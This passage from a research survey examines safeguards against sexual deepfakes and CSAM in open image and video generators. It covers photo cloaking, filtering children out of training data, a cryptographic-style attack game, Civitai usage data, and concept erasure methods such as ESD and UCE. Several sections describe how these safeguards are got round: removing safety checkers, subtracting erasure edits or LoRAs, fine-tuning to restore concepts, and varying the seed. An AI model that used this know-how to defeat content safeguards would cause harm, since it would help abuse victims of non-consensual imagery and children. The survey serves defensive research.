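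Some base models accept reference photos, so users can place the subject of a photo in a new scene without finding a separate module. Grebe and colleagues tested this with FLUX.2, using synthetic people and 150 requests, two-thirds of them defamatory or violent. An automated judge counted 83% of the attempts as successful. Because one model handles both the likeness and the scene, the developer can test for the combination and train against it, which it cannot do when the likeness comes from a separate module.

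### From trained face swaps to assembled pipelines

People made fake sexual images with photo-editing software long before generative AI, but doing it convincingly took skill and time. In December 2017, according to Ding and colleagues, Reddit users made dozens of nude pictures of famous women with a face-swap model. The original technique, as Li and colleagues describe it, used one encoder $E$ for two people and a separate decoder for each. The encoder learned what the two sets of faces had in common, such as pose and expression, and each decoder learned to draw one of the two people. To make a swap, the program encoded the target's face $x_t$ and decoded it with the decoder for the source person, $D_s$:

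$$x_{s \to t} = D_s(E(x_t))$$

Users had to retrain the face-swapping network for every new pair of people. This made celebrities easier subjects, because many images of their faces are easy to find.

"Undressing" software followed in 2019. One program had more than 95,000 active users. Its maker had trained it only on pictures of women, and researchers found that it could not generate pictures of men. The choice of training data limited what people could do with the model, though the maker surely didn't intend this as a safeguard. The limit remained because the program was a single-purpose tool that users ran without modifying it.

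Kamachee and colleagues distinguish two stages in the misuse of open diffusion models in 2022. At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion mostly made pictures of celebrities. Then, in September 2022, the month after its release, a fine-tuning method appeared that could train the model to depict a new person from three to five photos. Other techniques let users repaint part of an innocent photo or join one person's head to another's body. Communities packaged these techniques into ready-made workflows, and the range of possible victims widened from public figures to anyone with a few pictures online.

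The composition argument would predict this sequence. The base model's training data largely determined whom users could depict until they could supply a person's likeness themselves. The history isn't a controlled test, since user interfaces improved and the number of users grew over the same months. But a change in the base model's training data can't explain why private people became targets, because users used the same released weights throughout.

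By the mid-2020s, apps let users run such pipelines with a single upload button. Users have since begun to apply the same approach to open video generators, starting from a photo.

### Protecting the photos

If the person comes from a photo, perhaps the photo can be made useless to the machine. The idea is to add a faint pattern, $\delta$, before posting it. People see the same picture, but a network that processes it gets a misleading result. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Way To Steal My Face*, write the task for a photo $x$ and an image generator $G$ as

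$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{SIM}\big(\text{ID}(x),\ \text{ID}(G(x+\delta))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here ID is a network that computes an identity vector and SIM measures how similar two vectors are. The condition on the right limits how far any single colour value in the photo may change. The protector looks for an almost invisible change to the photo that makes the generated person resemble the real one as little as possible.

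Most early protections altered a person's photos so that an adapter trained on them would fail. Xiong and colleagues report that these protections work much less well against identity modules, which do no training on the photos and differ widely in how they pass a face to the generator. Their method is meant to work against both adapters and identity modules. It pushes the photo's identity vector away from the true one in two recognition systems, and steers the denoising steps away from the person's likeness. They report that a protective pattern computed with one model also worked on others and remained effective after ordinary image processing.

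Grebe and colleagues had a striking result against newer generators. While such a model draws, it repeatedly looks up details in the reference photo through attention. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ in one image gives to position $j$ in the other, their method chooses the pattern to maximize the entropy

$$-\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

in both directions, which spreads the attention so widely that the model cannot pick out the right details. On FLUX.2, changing colour values by at most 4 steps out of 255 cut the success rate for new scenes from 83% to 6%. Human raters saw nearly the same drop, from 89% to 7%. The protection was weaker on a second model, FIBO-Edit, where raters still accepted 22% of one set of ordinary edits, compared with 65% without protection.

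Open weights help the defender here, because computing the pattern requires access to the model's internals. The pattern also kept working on fine-tuned versions of the same model. But Grebe and colleagues computed it separately for each of the two models, and someone who wants to misuse a photo can pick a third model.

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 34 methods for protecting photos against generators that do no further training. Eight of them target face swappers or modules that generate a given person. All four face-swap protections had been tested against routine processing such as compression, but none against someone deliberately trying to remove the protection. Of the four that target identity modules and similar generators, two had been tested against an informed attacker. One test consisted of guessing random passwords for a feature that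 lets authorized users through. In the other, the attacker tried to clean the photo, and the protection weakened. The survey found no sustained real-world use of any of the 34 methods.

The survey also describes how the protector has to commit first, a disadvantage that better patterns cannot remove. Once the photo is public, an attacker can clean it, wait for a better tool or switch to a different model, and the protector cannot update the copies already in circulation. Identity modules make this worse because they can work from a single photo. When an adapter needed 20, protecting most of a person's photos might have spoiled the training set, but a module can use one that a friend posted unprotected, or one from before the person knew about this kind of protection.

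Developers of open models could help protect people's photos. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) propose that developers train their models to respond to protected photos. Such a model should meet four requirements: prevent unauthorized use of protected photos, behave normally with all others, work with the protection tools people already use, and keep its protection when someone modifies the weights to remove it.

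They tested the last requirement on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with paintings and one existing protection tool. First they trained the autoencoder to turn any protected picture into a high-contrast pattern. Then, as an attacker would, they trained it further to reproduce protected pictures normally. One pass through the attacker's training pictures removed the protection. So they changed the original training to include simulated attacks, rewarding the model for keeping the protection afterwards. Simulating only the first few steps of an attack made no difference. With longer simulations, the protection was still there after 20 passes, when the experiment ended.

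The extra training made the autoencoder worse for everyone else, roughly tripling its error on unprotected pictures. A second run kept noticeably less of the protection, and the researchers did not try an attack designed against their method. They call the gain "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

The proposal also depends on nobody getting an unprotected copy of the autoencoder, since swapping one in would restore the old behaviour without any training. That condition could hold for a new model released only in protected form, but not for a model that is already public. Protecting the autoencoder also doesn't stop the identity modules described above, because they don't send the photo through the part of the base model that Kang and colleagues trained to respond to it. In a face swap, Ana's photo goes to the recognition network and the swapper, and IP-Adapter passes the reference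 photo through a separate image network.

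## Filtering the training data

A developer chooses the pictures its model learns from, although it cannot control what people attach to the model later. The obvious filter removes pictures of prohibited content, and developers should always remove known CSAM. But removing these pictures does not by itself stop a model from producing such images, because the model can combine concepts it learned from separate pictures.

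### Choosing which concept to remove

Kale and colleagues measured how many examples a model needs before it can combine two concepts, such as blond hair and eyeglasses. They trained each model on 4,000 pictures of blond people without eyeglasses, plus a varying number of pictures of other people wearing them. With 750 pictures of eyeglasses, about 0.1% of the model's output showed a blond person in eyeglasses. With 1,000, the share was 1.5%. A second experiment, with black hair, used a sampling method meant to bring out whatever the model could do. With 64 pictures of eyeglasses, 9% of the output showed the combination, and with 250, 27% did. So a filter may make a combination rare in ordinary use but still allow someone to produce it deliberately.

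Models sometimes fail to combine concepts they have learned. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that models kept failing at new combinations even with longer training, or with a text encoder that cleanly separated concepts such as "red" and "apple". In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), models were trained on faces with four combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, then tested on generating the remaining combinations. Success was associated with a training objective based on continuous values, as in diffusion models, and with complete information about each picture's attributes during training.

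*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) proposes an explanation for the successes. In models that could draw more objects than any of their training pictures contained, the prediction for each part of a picture depended only on nearby pixels and the few conditions that concerned that part. For faces, this would mean that a model draws eyeglasses based on the pixels around the eyes, whatever the hair looks like. When Bradley imposed this structure on a model that had failed, it succeeded. A developer therefore can't count on its model being bad at a particular combination, since that depends on design details that vary between models.

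A filter can prevent a combination only by removing at least one of its ingredients. US law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, so the developer could remove children, sexual content or both. It could also remove people altogether, but few users would want an image generator that can't draw people. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team did this and could no longer get its model to draw any person.

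Creţu and colleagues studied filtering out images of children, which they consider a narrower and clearer category than sexually explicit conduct. Two non-profit groups, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, recommend this filtering for any training set that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations, but before the study nobody had tested whether the filtering worked. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs instead removed sexual content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and FLUX.2. Of the two approaches, only removing sexual content could help adult victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

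### A stand-in for illegal images

Researchers can't test a safeguard against CSAM directly. Kale and colleagues explain that in the United States, hotlines may hold the material and train detection software on it, but only law enforcement may generate it to test a model, and police forces might lack the money or expertise to do so. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that no federal law protects companies or researchers who want to run such tests.

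Creţu and colleagues therefore used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. The filter removes images of children, and glasses stand in for sexual content, which stays in the training data. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognizable a person is and whether viewers see the person as a child.

### Finding every picture of a child

A developer has to find pictures of children before it can remove them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detectors on 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Human labellers had marked which ones showed anyone under 18, including drawings and pictures of only part of a body.

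Searching captions for the words "child" and "children" found about a tenth of the pictures of children, and a language model given the captions found 59%. The best image-only detector found 88%. The best detector overall combined a model that used both picture and caption with a list of 556 words and phrases. It found 93.9%, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children, partly because it matched listed words even inside other words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

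The researchers then applied this detector to all 2,267,817 CC3M pictures they had been able to download. About 41.9% of these show people, 16.9% of those show a child, and the detector misses 6.1% of the children. The number left behind is therefore about

$$2{,}267{,}817 \times 0.419 \times 0.169 \times 0.061 \approx 9{,}800$$

At the same rates, the filter would miss more than four million pictures of children in a collection of a billion. It also removed 27.2% of CC3M, or about 617,000 pictures. By the same estimates, only about 151,000 of those showed a child, so about three in four were removed unnecessarily.

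Kale and colleagues list as an open problem whether a detector that removes even 99.9% of a concept's images would be good enough. In CC3M, that would leave about 160 pictures of children, more than the 64 pictures of eyeglasses that sufficed in one of their experiments. However, those 64 were in a training set of about 4,000 pictures, and 160 among more than a million might teach a model much less. The experiments do not show whether the number of examples or their share of the training set matters more.

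Better detection is also expensive. Creţu and colleagues estimate that labelling a collection the size of the one used for Stable Diffusion, one picture at a time, would take between 10 and 476 years depending on the method. Developers can divide the work among many machines, but they have to pay for them. For their second collection, LAION-Face, the researchers did not use the most accurate method because it would have cost $23,400 and taken 11,920 days without parallel processing. The detector they used instead found 87.3% of the children and left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children in the collection.

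### The security game

No detector finds every image of a child in the training data, so a filtered model may still be able to draw one. Creţu and colleagues measure how hard this is with a game borrowed from cryptography. One player, the developer, has released a model $M$, and the other, the adversary, wants a certain kind of picture.

The adversary first chooses a way of adapting the model, $T$, which may be to leave it alone. Next the adversary draws a prompt $p$ and some starting noise $z$ from whatever range of prompts and noise they prefer. The adapted model then produces a picture. Finally, a labelling function $L$ describes the picture, and the adversary wins if the label is the one they wanted, $\bar{l}$. The chance of winning with one picture is

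$$r = \Pr\big[L\big(T(M)(p,z)\big) = \bar{l}\,\big]$$

The adversary can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^n$. The measure $Q$ is the smallest $n$ for which this chance reaches 95%:

$$Q = \min\{\,n : 1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95\,\}$$

Suppose 23% of a model's pictures are successes, so $r = 0.23$. After 11 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.77^{11} = 94.4\%$, just below the threshold. After 12 it is 95.7%, so $Q = 12$.

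The adversary's total time is $t_1 + t_2 Q$, where $t_1$ is the time to adapt the model and $t_2$ the time to make and check one picture. A developer could call a model secure against a particular adversary if this total exceeded a very long period, such as 20 years. If each picture took ten seconds, $Q$ would have to be about 63 million, so at most one picture in 21 million could succeed. That goal suits a hosted model, which users can't normally alter. With open weights, users can change the model until $Q$ is small, so the adaptation itself has to be slow. Creţu and colleagues suggest that it should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

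### Filtered and unfiltered models compared

The researchers trained models with the same design as the first Stable Diffusion on two datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face. LAION-Face lists about 50 million pictures of human faces, drawn from the same kind of web data that Stability AI used. The researchers could still download 34.3 million of them. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on only those that passed the filter. Both models started from identical weights and received the pictures that passed in the same order, so the filter was the only planned difference.

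Acting as the adversary, the researchers wrote 900 prompts meant to produce a picture of a child wearing glasses and ran an automatic search for prompts that worked well. They recruited 1,135 people to judge the pictures on a seven-point scale, from very confident that a picture did not show a child wearing glasses to very confident that it did. A rating of at least "slightly confident" that it did counted as a success.

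| What the adversary did | $Q$, CC3M | $Q$, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Used the written prompts on the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Used the automatic search on the filtered model | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuned the filtered model, then used the written prompts | One more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered |

With the written prompts, the filter lowered the raters' confidence by more than two points on the seven-point scale. But *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that the filter added at most about ten attempts. Ten more attempts take a minute or two on a home computer with a good graphics card.

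$Q$ does not reflect one large effect of the filter, which is on apparent age. The people in the successful pictures looked about seven or eight with the unfiltered models and about 15 with the filtered ones. Both ages count as a child in the game, as they do in law, so this difference does not affect $Q$. The loose standard for success also keeps $Q$ low, because a picture counted even if a rater was only slightly confident.

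For the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained an adapter on 1,000 pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one graphics card. They did not need pictures of children in glasses because the model could already generate glasses. Afterwards, the filtered model needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered one. Raters were still less confident about its pictures, by 0.9 points for CC3M and 0.4 for LAION-Face, and the people in them still looked about three years older.

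The researchers also personalized the models, training them to depict one particular person. They used eight photos each of three young actors who had become famous only after the datasets were collected. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models in whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or resembled the right person. The test was small, with ten pictures per actor from each model and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the filter's estimated effect on generating a child wearing glasses was slightly negative for CC3M and slightly positive for LAION-Face, so there was no sign of a consistent barrier. This result makes sense because the photos used for personalization supply what the filter removed.

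Creţu and colleagues argue that filtering would protect larger models, such as commercial ones, even less, because a bigger dataset keeps more pictures of children at the same detection rate and a better model combines concepts more easily. The argument is sound, but their finding that $Q$ was lower for LAION-Face than for CC3M adds little support. LAION-Face is larger, but it also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and the filter used on it missed a larger share of the children.

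### What else the filter removes

Removing pictures of children also removes examples of the parents, toys and playgrounds in them. The researchers prompted the models with the single words "playground", "mother" and "woman". Filtering made the LAION-Face model much worse at generating playgrounds, probably because nearly every playground picture in a collection of faces has a child in it. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant loss, since more than half of the pictures in that collection have no people in them.

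Given the prompt "mother", the unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby. Filtering removed the babies, as intended, but it also made the women look older, by about 12 years for CC3M and 9 for LAION-Face. Raters were no less confident that the pictures showed a woman, and for CC3M they were more confident. With LAION-Face, the filter also made pictures of mothers and women more likely to look like paintings or other artwork.

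These changes barely showed up in a standard measure of overall image quality, so a developer relying on it could easily overlook them. The researchers also tried filters that removed fewer pictures by mistake, which solved some of the problems but created others. For example, the CC3M model lost the ability to depict playgrounds. Training on more data should make it easier for a filtered model to learn what a playground is, but it would not correct the bias from a filter that removes young mothers more often than older ones.

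### If the filter missed nothing

These results might be due to the 6% of children that the filter missed. To find out what a perfect filter could achieve, Creţu and colleagues needed a model that had certainly never learned a particular concept. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in August 2022, as the model and Sprigatito, a green, catlike Pokémon that first appeared in a game that November, as the concept.

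At first the model couldn't draw Sprigatito. The researchers tried simple prompts with the creature's name and ran 20 descriptions of it five times each, but none worked. They then trained adapters on 200 pictures of Sprigatito. Afterwards, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed it wearing glasses, a combination they had not set out to teach the model.

The name "gatito" might have helped, because it is Spanish for "little cat". So the researchers scrambled it to "Gtriiaostp" and trained again. When they adapted only the denoising network, the model could draw the creature in a forest but could not reliably draw it wearing glasses. When they also adapted the text encoder, 85 of 100 pictures were successful. The original name therefore made the task a little easier, but the method worked without it.

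The test shows that perfect filtering does not stop a user from adding a concept later, but it is weaker evidence of how hard that would be for other concepts. Sprigatito always looks much the same, and the model already knew about cats, cartoons and probably other Pokémon. Children vary far more in appearance, as does sexual content. Two hundred pictures might be too few to teach a category that broad to a model that had never learned anything like it. One researcher also judged all the pictures alone, though a cartoon cat in glasses is hard to misjudge.

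The glasses test has different weaknesses, most of which Creţu and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only pictures with faces, usually of people in ordinary clothes. Glasses are small and appear in millions of ordinary photos, whereas sexual content involves the whole body and may be harder for a model to combine with what it has learned about children. The researchers can't check how well results for glasses predict results for sexual images of children, because running that test would be a crime.

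The experiments also did not include the reverse test, in which the filter would remove images of glasses and keep images of children. That would have been closer to what Stability AI and Black Forest Labs did when they removed sexual content. This untested filter is probably the better one for open models, because identity modules already supply a person's appearance.

### What people did with filtered models

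Evidence on the removal of sexual content comes from the model variants that users made after release. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. Stability AI trained the 1.x models on largely uncurated web data, then filtered adult content from the data for the 2.x models. It did not disclose what it did for SDXL, the successor from July 2023. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two figures.

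| Generation | Variants tagged NSFW | Ratio to other variants | Other variants (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

Searches for pictures gave a similar result. Three search terms for sexual content returned 128 pictures made with 2.x, compared with at least 179,000 for 1.x and 300,000 for SDXL.

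The 2.x models had about 200 times fewer NSFW variants than the 1.x models. Most of that gap is not specific to sexual content, because the 2.x models also had about 80 times fewer variants of other kinds. The NSFW share also shrank, but only by a factor of about 2.4 (the ratio in the table fell from 0.49 to 0.20).

The filter may have made the 2.x models unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote one user who wrote that people abandoned 2.0 because it could not produce sexual content. If that is the main reason, the filter caused most of the 200-fold difference. But version 2.0 also lost much of its ability to imitate artists and depict celebrities when its text encoder changed, and the loss of celebrities could by itself have made the model less useful for NCII. The counts do not show how much each cause contributed, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design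 and users' preferences may have played a part.

SDXL would be a useful check because sexual use returned with it. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual content. They may be right, but SDXL's technical report does not address this, and part of their evidence is the rise in sexual use that the resumed training is supposed to explain.

Even if the filter caused the whole drop, the figures would show only that few people used the 2.x models for sexual content. People may not have made less of it overall, because anyone who disliked version 2.0 could keep using 1.x.

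Most variants tagged NSFW do not depict a real person. Because searching for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) would be unethical and often illegal, Kamachee and colleagues assume that the more people use a model for sexual content in general, the more they use it for NCII. They acknowledge that some models specialize in sexual cartoons, which weakens this link.

### Video models and the case of Wan

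Filtering apparently did not work for Alibaba's Wan 2.x, a family of open video generators that became one of the main tools for sexual AI video. Wan's technical report covers the filtering in one sentence, which says that Alibaba scored all its training data for sexual content and removed what was inappropriate.

Kamachee and colleagues studied ten popular families of open video models. For each they compared its share of search results for sexual content with its share of results for other content. A ratio above 1 means that the model is more prominent in sexual content than elsewhere. These are the four families that they single out:

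| Model family | Models, Reddit | Models, Civitai and an archive of it | Videos, Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Only Wan has a ratio above 1 in every column, so the evidence against the other three is less clear. Wan's ratio for videos is close to 1 because it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others.

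Alibaba may have set a lenient cut-off score for its filter, which would have left a great deal of sexual content in the training data. Or the filter may have worked, and users later trained the model on the kind of content it had removed. Kamachee and colleagues could not tell which, because Alibaba published no details about the filter and did not answer their questions.

Most other developers published even less. Of the ten, only Alibaba's report mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data, though the developer of CogVideoX said by email that it had done some filtering. None reported later training to suppress sexual content or described testing what its model could do after fine-tuning. Five prohibited NCII in their licences. Kamachee and colleagues read only reports in English, so they may have missed information from developers in other countries.

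It is therefore impossible to match filtering with use across the ten families. Mochi 1 had one of the lowest ratios for sexual content, at 0.05 on both Reddit and Civitai, even though its developer reported no safeguards. So a low ratio does not show that a developer filtered its data.

The alternatives available to users of Wan and Stable Diffusion 2.x may matter more than the quality of the models' filters. People who wanted sexual pictures in late 2022 could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.x, which was good and which they already had. Judging by its popularity for every kind of video, Wan was the best open model many users could get, so they had a reason to put work into changing it. If this is right, a filter looks most successful when it prevents the least harm, because users can easily use another model instead.

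### Whom a filter stops

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering protects hosted models a little and gives open-weight models "no protection". Kamachee and colleagues regard filtering as one of the main defences against NCII. The two groups largely agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as protection. Kamachee and colleagues accept, citing Creţu and colleagues, that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to produce sexual content.

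Creţu and colleagues focus on determined and capable people. People who seek CSAM already break the law, use sophisticated methods to get it and may share costs with others, so sixteen minutes of training will not deter them. If a safeguard has to stop such people, "no protection" is only a slight exaggeration. It leaves out the remaining difference in apparent age and the possibility that, after perfect filtering, a broad concept is harder to restore than a single Pokémon.

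Kamachee and colleagues have a larger and more varied group in mind. Many of those who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and some would give up if the model they downloaded did not do what they wanted. Let $N(c)$ be the number of people willing to put in an effort $c$ to make such an image. If a filter raises the effort from $c_0$ to $c_1$, it stops

$$N(c_0) - N(c_1)$$

people. Creţu and colleagues measured the increase from $c_0$ to $c_1$ and found it small. But a small increase could still stop many people if most of them would make hardly any effort. Nobody has measured $N$, and the Stable Diffusion counts are a poor substitute, because the effort remained at $c_0$ for anyone who used the older model.

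Filtering could plausibly reduce the number of offenders, and the case is stronger for NCII, where casual offenders are common, than for CSAM. It also depends on how long the extra effort remains necessary. If someone publishes an adapter that restores the missing concept, $c_1$ falls most of the way back to $c_0$ for everyone else. Few people did this for Stable Diffusion 2.x. For video models, Kamachee and colleagues found thousands of adapters on Civitai, including some made specifically for sexual content.

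## Refusal training, concept erasure and safety checkers

Filtering happens before training, so if a model has already learned an unwanted concept, the developer needs another way to keep it out of the pictures. A classic diffusion model has no step for declining a request, because it turns any prompt into a picture. A refusal has to come from another part of the system or take the form of a picture.

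### Where an image system can refuse

A service can check the prompt before it reaches the generator, either against a list of forbidden words or with a language model. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 uses language models to classify and rewrite prompts, according to *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). A program can also steer each denoising step away from unwanted concepts. *eval-unlearn* (2026) classifies this steering as a form of concept erasure, although it does not change the model's weights. A safety checker examines the finished image.

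An image-editing model takes a photo along with an instruction, and a developer can train it to return a picture that ignores certain instructions. This is the kind of refusal that the graders of FLUX.2 looked for. Here the refusal is in the weights, so a user cannot simply leave it out:

| Safeguard | Where it is | What someone running open weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Word list or language model that screens prompts | Separate program | Leave it out |
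| Steering during generation | Code that runs the model | Leave it out |
| Refusal tuning or concept erasure | Weights | Train the model further, attach an adapter or use another version |
| Safety checker | Separate classifier | Leave it out |

Some newer generators use a language model as their text encoder, and users need it to generate images. But the generator takes only arrays of numbers from the language model, so any refusal it might have written has no effect on the image.

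A safety checker $C$ gives a picture $x$ a score, and the program shows the picture only if $C(x)$ is below some threshold. Stable Diffusion's own checker replaces blocked pictures with black ones. A checker judges the picture itself, regardless of which adapter or face swapper helped make it. At the end of a pipeline on a company's server, it could catch combinations that no test of the base model covers, but the owner of a home computer can turn it off. *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (Pan, Gao and colleagues) adds that such filters leave the model as capable of harmful output as before. That limitation is the main reason researchers turned to changing the weights.

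### Steering the prediction away

Erased stable diffusion (ESD), a 2023 method, is a baseline in most of the experiments below. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) classes ESD as fine-tuning because it adjusts the weights gradually. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original network, with weights $\theta_0$, and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$.

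To erase Van Gogh's style, the developer takes a partly noised picture $z_t$ and runs the frozen copy on it twice, once with the embedding $e_c$ of "Van Gogh" and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the painter's name contributes:

$$d = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, e_c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

The training target starts from the empty-prompt prediction and moves the opposite way, by an amount that depends on a chosen strength $\eta$:

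$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta\, d$$

The developer then adjusts the second copy to minimize $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e_c) - \epsilon^* \rVert^2$. Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh". Then $d$ is 0.3, and with $\eta = 1$ the target is −0.1. After many training steps, using the painter's name in a prompt pushes the picture away from his style.

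Most systems apply guidance during generation, which strengthens the push. With guidance of strength $s$, the original model uses the empty-prompt prediction plus $s\,d$. If the training worked perfectly and didn't change the empty-prompt prediction, the erased model uses that same prediction minus $s\,\eta\,d$.

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so erasing one concept can damage others. Lyu and colleagues warn that ESD's training does not constrain how other concepts change, and that the model may start to produce arbitrary pictures. They found that the damage grows as a developer erases more concepts. Later methods usually add a term that penalizes changes to unrelated output.

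### Rewriting a layer in one calculation

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, computes the new weights directly. It edits the cross-attention layers, where a matrix $W_0$ turns the embedding of each word into a key or a value. Suppose the developer wants the word for a soda can, with embedding $c$, to have the effect of the word "seashell", with embedding $c^*$. Kim and Qi give the general form of the problem as finding a matrix $W$ that minimizes $\lVert Wc - W_0c^* \rVert^2$. Many matrices would do, so methods add a term to limit side effects. A simple choice is to keep $W$ close to the original:

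$$\min_W\ \lVert Wc - W_0c^* \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert W - W_0 \rVert_F^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer without any training:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{W_0(c^* - c)\,c^\top}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \mu}$$

When $\mu$ is close to zero, $Wc$ is almost exactly $W_0c^*$, so the rest of the network receives the signal for a seashell whenever the prompt mentions a soda can. UCE extends this approach to many concepts at once.

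The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-1 change, like the smallest possible adapter. A user who knows the term can subtract it and recover $W_0$.

### What the edits leave in place

Neither calculation requires the model to lose the ability to draw the concept. ESD trains the network to produce $-\eta\,d$ when the prompt names Van Gogh, where $d$ represents what his name used to add to the picture. The network could do this by still computing $d$ and then reversing its sign.

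UCE changes only how the model maps certain embeddings to keys and values. The layers that produce a soda can's metal and printed label are still there. For any input $x$ perpendicular to $c$, the product $c^\top x$ is zero, so $Wx = W_0x$ and the edit has no effect. An unusual description of a can might get past the edit in this way. A photo of a can might also get past it, because a module such as IP-Adapter has its own key and value matrices, which UCE does not edit.

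In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used the erasure method ESD to train a LoRA that suppressed nudity, then subtracted it from the original Stable Diffusion instead of adding it. The model produced sexual pictures from a prompt with no request for nudity. This suggests that the LoRA had learned a direction that suppresses nudity when added and promotes it when subtracted, since simply deleting knowledge would give no reason to expect such an effect.

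Some erased concepts come back without any change to the weights. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) varied only the random noise from which generation starts. Nearly 1,000 of 4,000 pictures from models that had undergone erasure still contained the erased concept. When prompts that had seemed safe with the benchmark's fixed starting noise were run with other noise, the concept returned in up to 55% of pictures, depending on the method.

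Their explanation is that a concept appears only from certain starting points, and erasure training samples those points too rarely. Concentrating the training on those points cut the failures by 61% on average across four methods. These results show that the suppression was incomplete and can be improved, but not how much of the ability would remain after more thorough erasure.

### What harmless fine-tuning brings back

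If a model regains Van Gogh's erased style after fine-tuning on his paintings, that is weak evidence that the erasure left any of the style behind, because the model could have relearned it from the paintings. Recovery after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures is stronger evidence, because those pictures cannot teach the style.

Kim and colleagues took versions of Stable Diffusion from which ESD had erased nudity and fine-tuned them on pictures of Pokémon. When both the erasure and the fine-tuning changed all the weights, the share of images that a classifier labelled unsafe rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. When both used LoRA, it rose from 3.9% to 20%. LoRA fine-tuning after a full-weight erasure left the share almost unchanged, at 8.9%. Another erasure method, which suppressed nudity more aggressively than ESD, did worse after fine-tuning, with some models reaching about 70%. *Unstable Unlearning*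 (2024) called the return of erased concepts "concept resurgence".

The unsafe pictures appeared early in the fine-tuning, before the model had picked up the Pokémon style. Kim and colleagues infer that undoing part of the erasure was the quickest way to reduce the training error. In the earlier notation, a user runs $W_0 + S + \Delta$, where $S$ is the change made by the safeguard and $\Delta$ is the change made by fine-tuning. If $\Delta$ contains some of $-S$, the two partly cancel. Subtracting the fine-tuning's LoRA from the original model made nudity less common, as it should if $\Delta$ contains some of $-S$.

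The proposed remedy, Modular LoRA, keeps the safeguard $S$ in a separate file. The user removes the file, fine-tunes the original model and reattaches the file, so the training has no safeguard to undo. This could help a well-meaning user or a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but anyone else can choose not to reattach the file.

They also fine-tuned FLUX.1 on the Pokémon pictures, which contained no artists' signatures. This raised the share of pictures with a signature from 3% to 25% when the prompt included a request for one. The ability to draw signatures must therefore have been in the released model. It is unclear whether Black Forest Labs had deliberately suppressed it, because the company had not published how it trained the model.

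He, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide more limited evidence in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* They applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove unsafe content, fine-tuned the model on pictures from the manga *Naruto*, and had people rate the output for 50 prompts. DoRA, in the last row of the table, is a variant of LoRA.

| Version of the model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked by the safety checker |
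|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then fully fine-tuned | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned with LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned with DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The checker turned seven of the edited model's pictures black, so the raters could not judge them, and the model's count of unsafe pictures could be anywhere from two to nine. The raters counted more than two after every kind of fine-tuning, but the counts for full fine-tuning and DoRA were below nine, so those increases may not be real. Only LoRA, with at least 11 unsafe pictures, exceeded the whole range. In a similar test on FLUX, unsafe pictures rose from three to seven out of 50, a difference that could easily be chance.

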